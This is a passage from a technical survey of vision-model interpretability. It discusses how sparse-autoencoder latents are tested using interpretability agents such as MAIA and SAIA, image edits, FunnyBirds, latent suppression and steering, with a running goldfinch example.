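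Han and colleagues also visually inspected the first 100 latents in each layer. In layer 22, about 14% were active away from their cause, while early layers had few such latents. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective, but the problem seems common enough to affect the six-patch test. A "yellow bird" feature could stay active on the grey breast because the goldfinch's back is still yellow. The researcher should therefore recolour all the yellow plumage, or first find out which patches drive the response.

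### Agents that run the experiments

Designing six patches by hand for each of several thousand latents would take a very long time. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues automate this work in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) with MAIA, a multimodal language model that writes and runs small programs. MAIA can retrieve the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. It can test a hypothesis by comparing the neuron's responses to a bow tie on a pet and one on a child, or by adding antelope horns to a horse.

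To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector and a segmentation model. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The third kind resembles a feature that responds to yellow only on a bird. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the true label. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of trials, and to that of MILAN, which describes only the top-activating images, in 73%. These figures combine all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found the second concept that the third kind requires.

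SAIA, a successor described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), did much better on a direct test of this. It adds a step in which the agent checks its conclusion by generating images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the scores don't separate clearly, the agent starts another round of experiments.

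Li and colleagues built five models that require two attributes together, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of these cases and MAIA in none. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to negative images that contain only some of the attributes, as the lemon and the sparrow do in the six-patch design. For five models that accept either attribute, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, and MAIA again in none. An agent may stop once it finds one attribute that works. If a feature represented "yellow bird or close-up lemon", an agent that found "yellow bird" might not try a lemon. The percentages are rough because there were only five models of each kind.

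Newer work has applied agents to sparse autoencoders. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds to label a latent. MAIA can be expensive to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 to describe 100 neurons in one model and about $116 for 100 neurons in another. About 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other needed a second run because the first produced no description.

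Agents are also difficult to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns about testing whether an agent can replicate earlier findings, because the agent may have memorised the published analysis or the human explanation may be incomplete. If a human expert labelled a feature "yellow bird" without testing it on an image of a lemon, an agent that correctly answered "yellow" would lose marks.

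### When an edit changes too much

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the image editor used by their agent, MAIA, sometimes failed to follow instructions, so they told the agent to request replacements rather than removals, for example a plain shirt instead of a bow tie. They also warn that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples.

Even a successful edit can change several properties at once. Turning a goldfinch's breast grey may also make it darker and reduce its contrast with the black wings. A generative editor might redraw the bird as a sparrow, and the researcher would then mistake an effect of species for an effect of colour. The reverse edit helps to check for this. If making the goldfinch's breast grey turns the feature off and making a sparrow's breast yellow turns it on, colour is the most likely explanation, because the two edits probably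 don't have the same side effects. Nauta and colleagues' edits to prototypes also risked changing several properties at once.

The choice of what to remove also matters. To validate LINE's labels, Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image editor to remove the labelled concept and measure how far the activation drops. Removing the whole bird from a goldfinch photograph would also remove the breast and the yellow, so the activation should fall to zero under any of the readings. Removing only the yellow would be more informative, because the bird and its breast would remain.

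### Birds with removable parts

A grey goldfinch or a bird without a beak may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model could be responding to the strangeness of the image rather than to the missing property. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this problem by including altered birds in the training data. They render 50 artificial species, each with a different set of parts, drawn at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 kinds of feet, 3 kinds of eyes and 9 tails.

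The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input. If the remaining parts fit several species, training treats all of those species as equally correct. The drop in the species' score when the beak is removed therefore measures how important the beak is. Hesse and colleagues used this to evaluate 24 combinations of models and explanation methods.

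Removing a yellow wing removes both its colour and its shape, so deletion alone can't separate "yellow" from "wing". Swapping it for a wing of the same shape in another colour could separate them. The dataset's species are random combinations of parts, with no families above them, so it has no natural counterpart to "bird" or "finch". The level of the parts is also a convention, as they were made as fine-grained as possible while still having one-word names and being attached to the body.

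Deleting one part at a time can also underestimate that part's importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one of them may hardly change the score, even if the model uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their deletion test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

Using unedited photographs avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) looks for latents that make up a larger share of the active latents in one insect species than in its genus. These latents help distinguish a species from its relatives, which suits the paper's aim of finding visible traits. But a "yellow" latent would pass the test for any species that is yellower than the rest of its genus, so the test doesn't show that a latent represents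 the species.

### Turning a latent down

Changing the feature requires no edit to the image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the patch vector directly. In the notation used earlier, the new vector is

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 removes the latent's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. The rest of the original vector stays in place, so the SAE's reconstruction errors don't affect the result.

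Stevens and colleagues used suppression to test their "blue feathers" latent. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to identify the species in CUB, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. It correctly classified a photograph of a blue jay, but after they suppressed the latent, it predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

Similarly, suppressing a "yellow feathers" latent changed the prediction from tropical kingbird, which has a yellow chest, to gray kingbird, which has a grey one. Suppressing a latent for a black necklace changed the prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks the necklace. Stevens and colleagues present these examples as qualitative demonstrations, so the examples don't show how often the method works.

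The new predictions fit a change of colour or marking, which counts against "wing" or "bird" as the meaning of the "blue feathers" latent. They don't rule out "blue jay". To see why, suppose a goldfinch's patch vector is $b + g$, where $b$ stands for what birds share and $g = 0.6y + 0.8m$ combines yellow with the goldfinch's other markings. If $b$, $y$ and $m$ are perpendicular and have length 1, suppressing different latents leaves these amounts:

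| Suppressed latent | Bird | Yellow | Other markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, along $y$ | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| goldfinch, along $g$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| goldfinch, along $b+g$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird, along $b$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first two rows both leave a bird without yellow, and a classifier might identify either one as a drabber species. Suppressing a "blue jay" latent could similarly remove the blue along with everything else that distinguishes a blue jay. Testing the latent on another blue bird, such as an indigo bunting, would help separate the readings, because a "blue feathers" latent should be active on it and a "blue jay" latent should not.

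In the third row, where absorption has occurred, suppressing the "goldfinch" latent also removes $b$, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the latent means "bird". Suppressing the separate "bird" latent changes nothing, because it is already inactive on that patch. A suppression experiment with no effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a property.

### Making the change visible

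Gu and colleagues argue that a changed prediction doesn't show which property caused the change, so they use a separately trained decoder to turn the modified patch vectors back into an image. In one example, the images that most strongly activated a latent showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the latent could also have represented the tail's pose or flight. Increasing the latent turned the tail white in the decoded image.

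To test whether such images help, they chose pairs of photographs that were similar overall but activated a latent very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict which photograph in each pair activated the latent more, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy for latents from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. NABirds is another collection of bird photographs.

| Evidence about the latent | NABirds | CUB | ImageNet |
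|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| Top-activating images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| Top-activating and decoded images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Top-activating and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 76.2% |

The decoded images add one or two percentage points for birds, whereas simple contrasts with ordinary low-activation images add six or seven. The results also provide little evidence about general latents, because Gu and colleagues excluded any latent active on more than 0.1% of images. An average species in CUB makes up 0.5% of the photographs, so this limit would exclude even a latent that responded to every photograph of one species.

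The intervention is imprecise. For patch latents, the response changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder could also add properties that usually occur with the intended one. For example, if it had learned that small yellow birds often have black caps, increasing "yellow" might also add a black cap.

Control was better for class-token latents, at 87.0%. The decoder can't use the class token, so Gu and colleagues changed a combination of the patch latents that influence it. For one class-token latent, these included patch latents for colour, shape and the presence of the object. A class-token latent for goldfinches could similarly depend on a "yellow" patch latent. Suppressing "yellow" would then weaken the goldfinch latent, but this wouldn't mean that the goldfinch latent represents yellow.

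In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a multimodal model a blank white image, add a latent's dictionary vector at every position and ask the model what it sees. Because the image contains no bird to suggest a label, this should help when a latent represents something that merely accompanies birds. For one latent, the top-activating images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image produced a description of branches with small, dark berries.

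Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In the model InternVL3, top-activating images with heat maps produced an animal description for 125 latents (41.7%) that the blank-image method described as background. When they hid the inactive patches instead, this happened for 6.3%. The comparison assumes the blank-image description is correct, so it doesn't measure how often that method is wrong.

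On most measures, the blank-image method alone did worse than using top-activating images. Adding the latent's vector while the model processed the top-activating images worked best. With heat maps, this raised the AUC on generated images from 0.79 to 0.84 for Gemma 3, but that measure can't detect labels that are too narrow. The label also depends on which words the language model tends to use, so the model might label a goldfinch latent "bird", as a person would.

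### Different tasks reveal different levels

The task limits what suppression can reveal. Stevens and colleagues' classifier chooses between bird species. If a "bird" latent adds the same amount to every species' score, suppressing it leaves the prediction unchanged, however strongly the latent represents birds. A task that includes things other than birds could reveal the latent's effect.

In a second task, Stevens and colleagues used a linear classifier to assign a category to each image patch from DINOv2's activations. When they suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch, the predictions for sandy patches became "earth, ground" or "water", and those for other patches hardly changed. Suppressing a latent that seemed to represent cars removed both the cars and a van from the predictions, so "car" may be too narrow a label. Suppressing a "bed" latent changed the prediction for the pillows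 to "pillow", which suggests that those patches contained information about both the whole and the part.

The effect also depends on the model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an image of a girl eating a chocolate cookie. With DINOv2, removing the "chocolate" direction from the patches showing the cookie changed the model's description of it to "sandwich". With CLIP, changing selected patches often had no effect, and changing all of them introduced unrelated objects. For example, an attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a person in a blue jacket by a fence. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) notes that changing latents can reduce accuracy when the SAE reconstructs the images' vectors poorly, and turns the intervention off then.

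Suppressing the goldfinch feature might change the predicted species but not the answer to "What colour is this?" That would show that the species classifier uses the feature, but the feature could still represent yellow, because another latent might supply the colour for the answer. If suppressing it changed both the species and the colour answer, a theory that bases content on use would still have to specify which use determines what the feature represents.
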